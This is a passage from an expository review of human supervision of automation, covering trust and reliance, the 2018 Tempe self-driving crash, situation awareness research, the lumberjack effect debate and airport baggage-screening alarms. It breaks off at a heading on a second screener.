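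People do not keep compliance and reliance entirely separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had people do a tracking task while monitoring a system with an imperfect alarm. An alarm that often missed faults seemed to reduce only reliance, but one that often gave false alarms reduced both. One likely reason is that a false alarm interrupts people and is obvious once they check, whereas they may never notice a miss. If their trust also lacks specificity, so that they form one opinion of the whole machine, false alarms will make them doubt it when it is silent as well. Designers who make a detector more sensitive to avoid misses may therefore lose some of the reliance they hoped to gain.

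### What people say and what they do

Stated trust often predicts behaviour poorly, which is a serious objection to this research. In Jieun Lee's replication, the correlation between overall trust and time in automatic mode was only 0.31, so trust accounted for about 10% of the variation in use. Three operators never used the automatic pump and three others used only that pump, however their trust changed. General attitudes can be even more misleading. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency detected 53% of automation failures, while those who seemed less prone to it detected 19%.

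Chavaillaz and colleagues found a similar mismatch among 30 certified screeners and 31 students, half of whom worked with an aid. The two groups gave similar trust ratings, but the screeners complied with the aid and relied on it more. This is limited evidence of a mismatch, because the measures count agreement with the aid, whatever the cause. The aid never missed a target, so its "no target" messages were always correct, and a skilled screener would have agreed with them more often than a student even without reading them.

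Lee and See reply that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust helps to form an intention to rely on the machine or not, and circumstances affect whether the person acts on that intention. An operator may trust the automatic pump but be too busy to set it up, or distrust it but have too much other work to run the pump by hand. Operators' self-confidence also affects their reliance, as it did in the simulated plant.

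This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because some other factor can explain almost any mismatch afterwards. The theory is more convincing when researchers measure the other factors in advance, as Lee and Moray did with self-confidence. Designers have reason to record what operators do as well as ask them how they feel, because a questionnaire cannot show whether operators would catch the machine's next error.

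### AI systems with unpredictable errors

The plant's operators could regain trust in a faulty pump because they could see the fault and learn its pattern. Gaube and colleagues point out that current AI systems are probabilistic and opaque, and that their effectiveness can change over time (model drift). They also write that the conditions for effective human oversight are not yet understood. Their paper proposes a framework and does not test experimentally whether the findings from the plant apply to AI.

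Some of those findings probably transfer to AI systems. People will still compare an AI system with their own ability, and someone who stops using it will still not see it improve. The trust equation is less likely to transfer, because its fault term represents errors that visibly affected the flow of milk. A fluent wrong answer may have no visible effect for weeks, if ever, and trust can keep rising in the meantime. The plant results suggest that when people do notice errors that follow no pattern, they will lose more trust than the size of the errors warrants.

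The two human-AI experiments described in the section on circuit boards suggest that poor resolution is a particular problem, since people had trouble telling which of a model's answers deserved their trust. Lee and See hoped that information about a machine's process would improve calibration, though they warned that its presentation mattered. The 2025 experiment gives reason to doubt that hope, because the raters saw the model's reasoning and still relied too much on the model. An explanation can evidently make an answer more persuasive without making its errors easier to find. Both experiments tested whether people accepted a model's judgements, so they do not show how trust in such a model falls and recovers over months of use.

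Individual users find drift difficult to detect because each case gives little evidence about the system's overall accuracy. Gaube and colleagues recommend that others, such as the system's developers, monitor its aggregate results over days or weeks and retrain it if necessary. Users would also need to hear about any change, or their trust would still reflect the system's past performance.

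## The Tempe crash and experiments on taking over from automation

A person supervising a self-driving car may have only a few seconds to notice a problem, while operators of the pasteurizing plant had minutes to notice a faulty pump. Just before 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the car and Vasquez did.

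### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification and prediction | Operator |
|---:|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
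| 3.9 | Vehicle travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; one-second pause begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
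| 0.2 | Pause ends; alarm sounds | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual behavior of that kind of object. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated Herzberg as a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, although the sensors repeatedly located her, the software never identified her as a person walking across the road.

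Uber had also restricted emergency braking, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. In signal detection terms, it chose a strict criterion and left the operator to deal with the misses. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g, or braking that built up too abruptly, the software held off for one second. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. If the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. It would not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

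The pause was only part of the problem, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. When the pause began, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact. Police tests put its maximum braking on that road at 0.92 g, which could have stopped it in about 68 feet if the brakes had acted at once. But by a rough calculation, braking without the pause and within the software's limits would still have led to an impact at 30 to 35 mph.

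The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British organisation, Thatcham Research, obtained similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

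### The operator's lapse and the design of her job

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone, which company rules forbade. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile.

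The operator could have prevented the crash. A police officer driving the same car at night saw a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause.

The NTSB also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Moray and Inagaki's objection to that label is weak here, because no sensible schedule of glances would include 26 seconds without looking at the road. But Vasquez had put the phone in place before the car left the garage, so her attention did not simply fade during the drive, as it does in a vigilance experiment. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and may have learned that the car seldom needed her. The investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed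 any video of her earlier drives, which might have shown when the habit began.

Nineteen minutes before the crash, an alert announced that the software was disengaging, and the operator took control within three seconds. Nothing in the car then required her to act until an alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact. Her job also required her to notice hazards when there was no alarm, and experiments had shown for decades that people do this badly.

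Uber had made the job harder in the autumn of 2017. Until then, one operator watched the road while a second sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. Skitka's experiment with pairs of students suggests that adding a second person helps less than one might hope, since each may leave the checking to the other. Even so, a second operator would probably have noticed the television show.

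Each car had a camera that filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks still caught 18 operators using their phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Vasquez was not one of the 18, and she received an award for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

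The operator's own decision to watch television was a serious one, but at least 18 other operators had broken the same rule, so replacing her would not have removed the risk. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs.

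The criminal case dealt only with the operator, Vasquez, whom prosecutors charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). According to LAist, the offence was an "undesignated felony", which could later become a misdemeanour.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause and let braking build up faster. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so that result does not show that the pause had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

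### Situation awareness and how to measure it

The estimate of two to four seconds is for an attentive driver. A supervisor who is watching the road may need longer, because someone who has not been driving may not have worked out what is about to happen. Researchers discuss this problem in terms of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into three levels:

- Level 1 is perceiving what is there, such as a person with a bicycle near the median.
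- Level 2 is understanding what it means: she is crossing the road, and the car is not slowing down.
- Level 3 is projecting what will happen next: she and the car will reach the same place in about four seconds.

A supervisor needs this awareness of the automation as well as of the road. Endsley cites an Airbus A320 that crashed while approaching Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have confused two autopilot modes and entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. They could have read the digits "33" correctly and still misunderstood what the aircraft would do.

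The best-known way to measure situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks questions about the situation. In a driving simulator, the questions might be where the nearest pedestrian is, which way she is moving and whether the car will have to brake. The experimenter compares the answers with the true state of the simulation and can score each level of awareness separately.

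SAGAT can therefore detect poor awareness before anything goes wrong, whereas an investigator who infers it from a crash cannot tell whether the driver failed to understand the situation or understood it and reacted too slowly. Participants' own ratings are less useful because people cannot report what they have failed to notice. SAGAT is limited because its questions may teach participants what to watch for, and because operators have little reason to memorise a reading they can find at a glance. It also requires a simulation, because real traffic cannot be paused.

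### Losing an expert system's help

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, used situation awareness to explain why people have trouble taking over from automation. Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices by applying rules. In different conditions, people worked alone, received recommendations, had to approve the program's choice, could only veto it, or left the whole decision to it. The expert system then failed, and they had to decide for themselves.

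Automation slowed people's decisions after the failure, and this slowing was associated with low situation awareness. People who had kept more control lost less situation awareness. Participants under full automation perceived the elements of the situation about as well as those who worked by hand, but understood them less well.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. This is plausible, since people generally remember an answer better if they produced it themselves, but the link between low awareness and slow decisions does not prove that one caused the other. Choosing a route also takes much longer than avoiding a pedestrian, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how many seconds a driver would need.

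*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) described an "automation conundrum" in which operators' awareness declines as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, making them less likely to be able to take over when it fails. Bainbridge had made much the same argument about process plants, but by 2017 enough experiments existed to check how consistently it held.

### The lumberjack effect

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage, such as information analysis, or automated a later stage, such as selecting actions. They expected more automation to improve routine performance but make failures worse, and called this the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder.

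Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment, giving tied ranks to any that did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that is +1 if the outcome always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls. If there are three degrees and only the highest improves performance, tau is about 0.82. Tau measures how consistent an effect is but not how large, since a small improvement counts as much as a large one if both are significant.

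| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---:|---:|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The overall pattern supports the lumberjack effect, but the result for awareness is weak. Awareness declined in only five of the 11 experiments, did not change in four and improved in two. Onnasch and colleagues also counted errors of omission and commission as signs of lost awareness. This makes it harder to explain errors by lost awareness, because in some experiments the errors are the evidence for it.

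The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected or carried out actions. Average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advised designers to keep people who may have to take over involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no middle level of automation that avoided the trade-off.

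This advice seems sensible, but the figure of −0.90 is based on little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. One was the life-support experiment, where the harm appeared only when the aid carried out repairs, not when it just recommended them.

### The dispute over realistic work

Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and many of the tasks were simple. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed procedures to test the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose, their workload did not fall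 as expected, and they handled failures no worse.

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, made five objections. The most important was that the failures were in the plant, such as a valve that did not close, while the automation, the software that guided the crews through the procedures, kept working. However automated it was, a working aid could well help people deal with a faulty valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself stops or gives wrong advice.

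Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of awareness, which was based on questions about how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, and SAGAT tests the second kind of knowledge. They further objected that Jamieson and Skraaning had not measured routine performance, that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a difference, and that the operators' own ratings did indicate more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

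In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their conclusion that designers lack evidence for the effect in complex work. In their earlier reply to Kaber, they had agreed with the sociologist Charles Perrow that simple and complex systems differ in kind. If so, more experiments on simple tasks would not help predict how a control room will behave, and researchers should build up principles from observations of complex work.

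Wickens and colleagues seem right that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test, because the effect appears only when the aid fails. But their objections do not establish that the effect occurs in real plants, and they accept that this remains an open question. The experiment is still useful to a designer concerned mainly with faults in the plant. Settling the dispute would require making the procedure software itself fail, with expert crews who did not expect it, and with enough crews to tell a small effect from none.

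### Supervising automated cars

In this dispute, the evidence for the lumberjack effect is strongest for cases like the Tempe crash, in which the automation had been selecting and carrying out every action and then failed. The car industry uses its own six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver monitors constantly. At Level 3, the driver need not monitor but must take over when the car signals. Uber was aiming for Level 4, at which the car needs no driver within a defined area, but its test operators had the same monitoring job as a Level 2 driver.

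Ordinary drivers also have trouble supervising automation. The NTSB found that inattention and over-reliance on automation contributed to crashes of Level 2 cars in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. These findings agree with the driving-simulator experiments described in the section on the Mackworth clock test.

The wider evidence is less consistent, which led Vasta and Biondi (2025) to conduct the meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some earlier experiments found that partial automation led to an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Findings on how often drivers look away from the road were also mixed, although some studies reported a marked increase. Drivers do not all respond to partial automation as Vasquez did, and a low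 workload does not reliably show that they have stopped monitoring.

A remote operator who supervises several vehicles must also divide attention between them. Two of the 18 experiments, by Cummings and Mitchell (2007) and Calhoun and colleagues (2009), studied the supervision of uncrewed aircraft and found no loss of situation awareness with more automation. Neither provided data on how well people performed the task by hand after the automation failed, so they help little in deciding how many vehicles one person could safely take over.

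After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers find better ways to detect when drivers are disengaged and alert them. Uber's later camera system, which alerted operators who looked away for several seconds, would very probably have caught Vasquez's longer glances. It would be less help with a driver who looks at the road without following what is happening. Endsley and Kiris's participants had this kind of problem under full automation.

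## Airport baggage screening: resolving the machine's alarms

Unlike the operator in Tempe, who got almost no warning from the software, many airport screeners get a great many warnings, nearly all of them false. Software that looks for explosives in cabin bags can raise an alarm on up to a fifth of harmless bags. The X-ray image stays still while the screener examines it, but the screener is under time pressure because passengers are waiting for their flights. Screeners often take only about six seconds to search an image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019).

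### The image, the detector and the two modes

The colours in the image roughly indicate what objects are made of. Orange usually means organic material, which includes most explosives but also food and clothes. Blue means metal, green means something in between, and black means the object is too dense for X-rays to pass through. Where objects overlap, the machine averages their atomic numbers, so an orange explosive under a blue metal object may turn green. The screener has to look for orange and for blue or black in the same few seconds. Donnelly and colleagues describe experiments in which people searching for two colours looked more often at objects of neither colour.

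A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually joined by wires, and trained screeners recognise these parts well. An explosive without the other parts is much harder to recognise because it can look like any other organic lump. It is still dangerous, since someone could add the other parts after the checkpoint.

Newer X-ray machines show each bag from two directions and have an explosives detector, which draws a red frame around anything that might be explosive. These detectors don't look for guns or knives, so the screener still has to search the whole image. There are two ways to deal with a red frame:

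- In *on-screen alarm resolution*, the screener examines the marked area and decides whether the bag is harmless. If in doubt, the screener sends it to secondary search, where a colleague tests it for traces of explosive or opens it.
- In *automated decision*, every bag with an alarm goes to secondary search, whatever the screener thinks of the marked area. The screener still looks for weapons, and for bombs that the detector has missed.

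Countries differ in which mode they use (CASRA, *Science & Security Issue 22*, 2019). CASRA is a Swiss centre that studies security screening and supplies training software for it. Its chairman, Adrian Schwaninger, co-authored most of the baggage experiments described below, so they are not fully independent of one another.

### How often an alarm is right

*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors of this kind find 75–90% of explosives and raise false alarms on 6–20% of other bags. The share of alarms that are correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV) depends on how common explosives are. Real bombs are extremely rare, but airports add fake ones to test screeners. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) estimates that these raise the share of images showing explosives to 1–2%. In the 2025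 experiment, bombs appeared in 12% of images.

The table assumes that a lax detector has the highest figure in each range and a strict one the lowest, and that both detect fake explosives as well as real ones. The rate of one real bomb in a million bags is invented.

| Share of bags with explosives | PPV, lax detector (90% hits, 20% false alarms) | PPV, strict detector (75% hits, 6% false alarms) |
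|---|---:|---:|
| 12% (2025 experiment) | 38% | 63% |
| 2% (at work, with tests) | 8% | 20% |
| 1% (at work, with tests) | 4% | 11% |
| One in a million (real bombs) | 1 alarm in 222,000 | 1 alarm in 80,000 |

A working screener therefore sees between 4 and 22 false alarms for every correct one, and almost all the correct ones are tests. Alarms are correct much more often in experiments, because researchers need enough bombs to measure how well people find them. If frequent false alarms make screeners dismiss correct ones, they probably do so more often at work than in the laboratory.

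### Dismissing true alarms

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, had 122 screeners search simulated cabin bags for guns, knives, bombs and bare explosives. They compared three detectors, with the screeners resolving alarms on screen. One detector resembled the machines in use, one raised fewer false alarms but missed more explosives, and one imitated a policy of switching the detector on for only a quarter of bags. The screeners' compliance, the share of alarms after which they rejected the bag, closely followed the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that were correct.

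| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | PPV | Compliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Similar to those in use | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

A perfect screener, who rejected every bag with a true alarm and passed every bag with a false one, would also have a compliance equal to the PPV, so these compliance figures can't show whether screeners trusted the alarms as much as the alarms' accuracy warranted. Screeners using the first detector dismissed about half of its true alarms on bare explosives, and would have found more of these explosives by rejecting every bag it flagged. Hügli and colleagues interpret this as a strong cry-wolf effect.

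The screeners complied more often with true alarms than with false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random. They also cleared most of the first detector's many false alarms, so they rejected about as many harmless bags with it as with the other two. They found 79–88% of complete bombs with every detector, even when the detector itself found only 21%.

Bare explosives are hard to recognise, so some of the dismissals may have come from misreading the image. A later experiment, *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022), helps to separate image difficulty from alarm reliability. Bombs were hidden inside laptops and other electrical goods. One group of screeners saw the goods in separate trays, and another saw them inside packed bags, where the bombs are harder to spot. In both groups the detector marked 12 of 16 bombs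 and raised 34 false alarms, for a PPV of 26%.

Screeners dismissed 42% of the true alarms when the electronics were in trays and 54% when they were in bags. The alarms were equally reliable in both groups, so reliability can't explain the difference. The averages suggest that the harder images of packed bags didn't make screeners worse at telling true alarms from false ones. Screeners rejected 58% of the truly alarmed items and 13% of the falsely alarmed ones in trays, compared with 46% and 8% in bags, which gives a d' of about 1.3 in both cases. They seem to have adopted a stricter criterion for rejecting packed bags, though the difference in how often they rejected falsely alarmed items was not statistically significant.

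With 34 false alarms for every 12 true ones, and assuming equal bell curves for true and false alarms, the screeners' criteria would have been optimal if missing a bomb were only 1.1 to 1.5 times as bad as searching a harmless bag. Screeners surely consider a missed bomb much worse than that. They may have been trying to give as many correct answers as possible, as people often do in a test, or they may have carried over their habit of clearing false alarms at work.

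The detector left four bombs unmarked, and screeners missed 60% of these bombs in trays and 82% in bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses to screeners relying too much on the absence of an alarm, but the evidence for this is weak. Screeners with the detector found a little over half of all the bombs in trays, and a comparison group without it found fewer. Screeners might therefore have missed about 60% of the unmarked bombs in trays even without the detector. No group searched the bags without a detector, so the 82% has no baseline.

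### Alarms in the wrong place

An alarm can also do harm when the bag contains something dangerous but the frame marks something else, an error called a miscue. Huegli and colleagues (2025) tested whether miscues from an explosives detector cause screeners to miss guns and knives, which the detector isn't meant to find. They ran the experiment with 112 screeners at one airport and analysed the results of 99. Each screener had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 534 images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife.

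The detector marked 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 incorrect alarms in every condition. Only the images with the incorrect alarms differed:

| Condition | Incorrect alarms on harmless bags | Miscues on bags with a gun or knife | Bombs found | Knives found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 93% | Most |
| Miscues only | 0 | 32 | 92% | Fewer |
| Both | 16 | 16 | 90% | Fewer |

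Screeners found significantly fewer knives in both conditions with miscues, a difference that Huegli and colleagues put at about 8%. The effect on guns, which are larger and easier to recognise, was smaller and less consistent. The differences for bombs were not significant.

Half of the knife images in the miscues-only condition had a miscue. If the 8% loss is in percentage points and came entirely from those images, miscues lowered detection on them by about 16 points. In the mixed condition, only a quarter of the knife images had a miscue, yet screeners found no more knives than in the miscues-only condition. One explanation is that screeners in the miscues-only condition learned to use the errors. Every incorrect alarm in that condition was on a bag with a gun or knife, so anyone who recognised a frame as wrong had good reason to keep looking. In the mixed condition, only half of the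 incorrect alarms were on such bags, so a wrong frame was a weaker clue. At a real airport, where weapons are rare, a wrong frame would be almost no help in finding one.

Miscues may make people stop searching too early, because they feel finished once they have dealt with the frame. Response times did not differ between the conditions, so the screeners don't seem to have hurried overall. Eye-tracking would show whether they failed to look at the knife or looked at it without recognising it. The effect was larger in a 2005 experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, in which students searched black-and-white images for knives and missed most of them when the aid marked the wrong place. Colour, training and a detector that looked for a different kind of object may all have reduced the effect among the professionals.

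The screeners' trust ratings averaged about 3 out of 7 in every condition, so a manager who surveyed them would not have learned that one kind of error was causing them to miss knives.

### Searching every bag with an alarm

Automated decision prevents screeners from dismissing a true alarm. It may even make miscues useful, because a bag with a knife in it still goes to secondary search when the machine marks the wrong item, and the person who opens the bag may find the knife. However, staff have to search many more harmless bags.

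Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared both modes with screening without a detector, in two experiments with screeners from two international airports. Automated decision gave the best detection, with a slightly higher false alarm rate that the researchers considered acceptable in practice. Detectors helped screeners with less than a year's experience find both complete bombs and bare explosives, but helped experienced screeners only with bare explosives, because they already found complete bombs well. Similarly, Chavaillaz and colleagues found that an aid for guns and knives improved detection by students but not by certified screeners.

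The table uses Huegli and colleagues' 2022 results to roughly estimate the benefits and drawbacks of automated decision. It assumes that screeners treat unmarked items the same way in both modes and that secondary search finds every bomb. The experiment tested only on-screen resolution.

| | Bombs sent to search, of 16 | Harmless items sent to search, of 336 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Electronics in trays, on-screen resolution | 8.6 | 32 |
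| Electronics in trays, automated decision | 13.6 | 61 |
| Electronics in bags, on-screen resolution | 6.2 | 12 |
| Electronics in bags, automated decision | 12.7 | 43 |

When electronics stay in the bags, automated decision doubles the number of bombs that reach secondary search, but more than triples the number of harmless bags sent there. That is about five extra searches for each extra bomb, which is worthwhile, but bombs are far rarer at an airport. If one bag in a million contained a real bomb, each extra bomb found would require about 230,000 extra searches. At three minutes each, they would take 11,500 hours, which is still little work for saving an airliner. If the true rate were one in a billion, they would take 11.5 million hours, and the case for automated decision would depend much more on whether the searches deter attacks.

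A more immediate limit is how many bags airports can search without holding up the queue. Computer simulations that CASRA cites suggest that current staff could check every alarm if the detector alarmed on about 5% of bags, but that 20% would be impractical. Newer detectors that use computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image of the bag, may have false alarm rates below 5%. If so, the main practical objection to automated decision would disappear.

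CASRA recommends that when the PPV is below 0.5, airports either use automated decision or tell screeners to send every bag with an alarm to secondary search. In practice, almost every detector falls below that threshold. If 1% of bags contained explosives, even a detector with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate would have a PPV of about 0.14. To reach 0.5, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

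Automated decision does not entirely remove the cry-wolf problem, because the people who do the secondary searches will also find that nearly every alarm is false. They have better evidence than an X-ray image, but they too may become less thorough. The experiments on screening images did not test whether they do. A less drastic option is to give screeners a fixed procedure for examining alarms. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018), in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, thought this could improve detection with three-dimensional images.

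### Alarms with degrees of confidence

Alarms might also be more useful if they indicated how confident the machine was. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested this in a simulated subway checkpoint, where students searched bags for guns, knives, scissors and cutters. The aid gave its advice in three ways:

- A *binary alarm* labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe".
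- A *likelihood alarm* added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for cases in which the machine was less confident.
- The *automated decision* mode hid the bags that the machine judged safe, so the person checked only those marked "Danger".

The third mode is also called automated decision, but it is almost the opposite of the airport version, in which screeners cannot dismiss an alarm. In the subway version, screeners have no chance to find items the machine has missed. With the aid that was right 70% of the time, this would have hidden 9 of every 30 forbidden items from them.

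Each student used all three kinds of advice, for 100 images each, from a machine that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. With the binary alarm, students and machine together had a higher d' than the machine alone at every level of reliability, but the advantage shrank from about 70% to 11% as the machine improved. With the likelihood alarm, their joint performance was best at 80% reliability. At 90% it fell to a d' of 1.87, below the 2.56 of the machine alone.

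Zhou concludes that less reliable machines should use likelihood alarms and more reliable ones should use binary alarms or automated decision. The evidence is too weak to support this advice. Each level of reliability had only six participants, and the two kinds of alarm differed significantly only at 90% reliability. Zhou also excluded one person for being less accurate than the aid, which makes the combination of person and machine look better than it was. Zhou did not compare performance under automated decision with performance under either kind of alarm, so the only evidence for automated decision comes from trust ratings and interviews.

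The poor result at 90% is still surprising, because the four labels contain all the information that the two labels do. A person could have treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe", which would have made the alarm binary. Zhou suggests that the extra labels caused stress and confusion, which seems possible when people have nine seconds per image.

Likelihood alarms may be more useful at real checkpoints, where most alarms are false. In Zhou's test, 30% of bags contained a forbidden item, and the 90% aid's "Danger" label was right 89% of the time and its "Warning" label 43%. If only 1% of bags contained one, these figures would fall to about 16% and 2%. An airport could then search every "Danger" bag and leave the "Warning" bags to the screener, which would take much less work than searching them all. This approach would need testing with professional screeners and much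 rarer targets.

### Why rare targets are easy to miss

Screeners would have trouble with rare targets even without a detector. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues varied how often targets appeared in the images people searched, and found that people missed a larger share of targets when they were rare. This low-prevalence effect, unlike the vigilance decrement, does not depend on how long someone has been watching.

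In 2010, Wolfe and Van Wert attributed the effect to changes in two criteria. When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up sooner when they have found nothing. The second change matches Drury's stopping model, in which inspectors do best to spend less time on each item as defects become rarer.

The first change can be large even if the screener's ability stays the same. Suppose a screener has a d' of 2.5 and aims to maximize correct answers. If half of the bags contain a target, a screener using the best criterion catches 89% of the targets. If 10% do, the screener catches 64%, and if 3% do, 44%. At one in a million, the screener would do best to pass every bag. Real screeners don't aim only for correct answers, because they know that a missed bomb matters more than a delayed passenger, but the example shows how rarer targets favor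 passing more bags.

### Fake threats

Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Together with covert tests, this raises the prevalence of prohibited items to about 2–4%. It also gives screeners regular feedback on their performance, which they would otherwise rarely get. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who detect too few of the projected threats and let them return to work only after they pass a test.

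Threat projection largely avoids the loss of trust that Bainbridge expected from artificial computer failures, because it inserts fake targets into the bag images and does not alter the detector's advice. But it works only if the fakes look real. Otherwise, screeners may learn to spot badly inserted images and score well by doing so.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport. They judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In all, 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags.

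Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the projected threats on average. They may have detected some of them because the images looked fake, so the figure probably overstates how many real weapons they would find. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that projection still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images looked realistic. This is reasonable, but they did not test whether projection improves the detection of real threats. Airports could at least avoid many of the least realistic images by projecting threats onto bags more often than onto loose items in trays.

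### Breaks after 20 minutes

European rules also require a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous screening. An airport therefore needs the equivalent of one and a half people to keep one X-ray screen in constant use. The limit looks sensible given the results of Mackworth's clock test, but searching a bag is more complex, and performance often declines less over time on complex tasks.

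Direct evidence for 20 minutes in particular is limited. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a dissertation from the University of Basel, notes that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time, and that many airports would find longer sessions more practical. The 2022 and 2025 baggage experiments don't provide this evidence, because both gave every screener a ten-minute break after the first half of the images. Breaks are unlikely to remove the low-prevalence effect, because a rested screener still expects to find almost nothing.

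### A second screener

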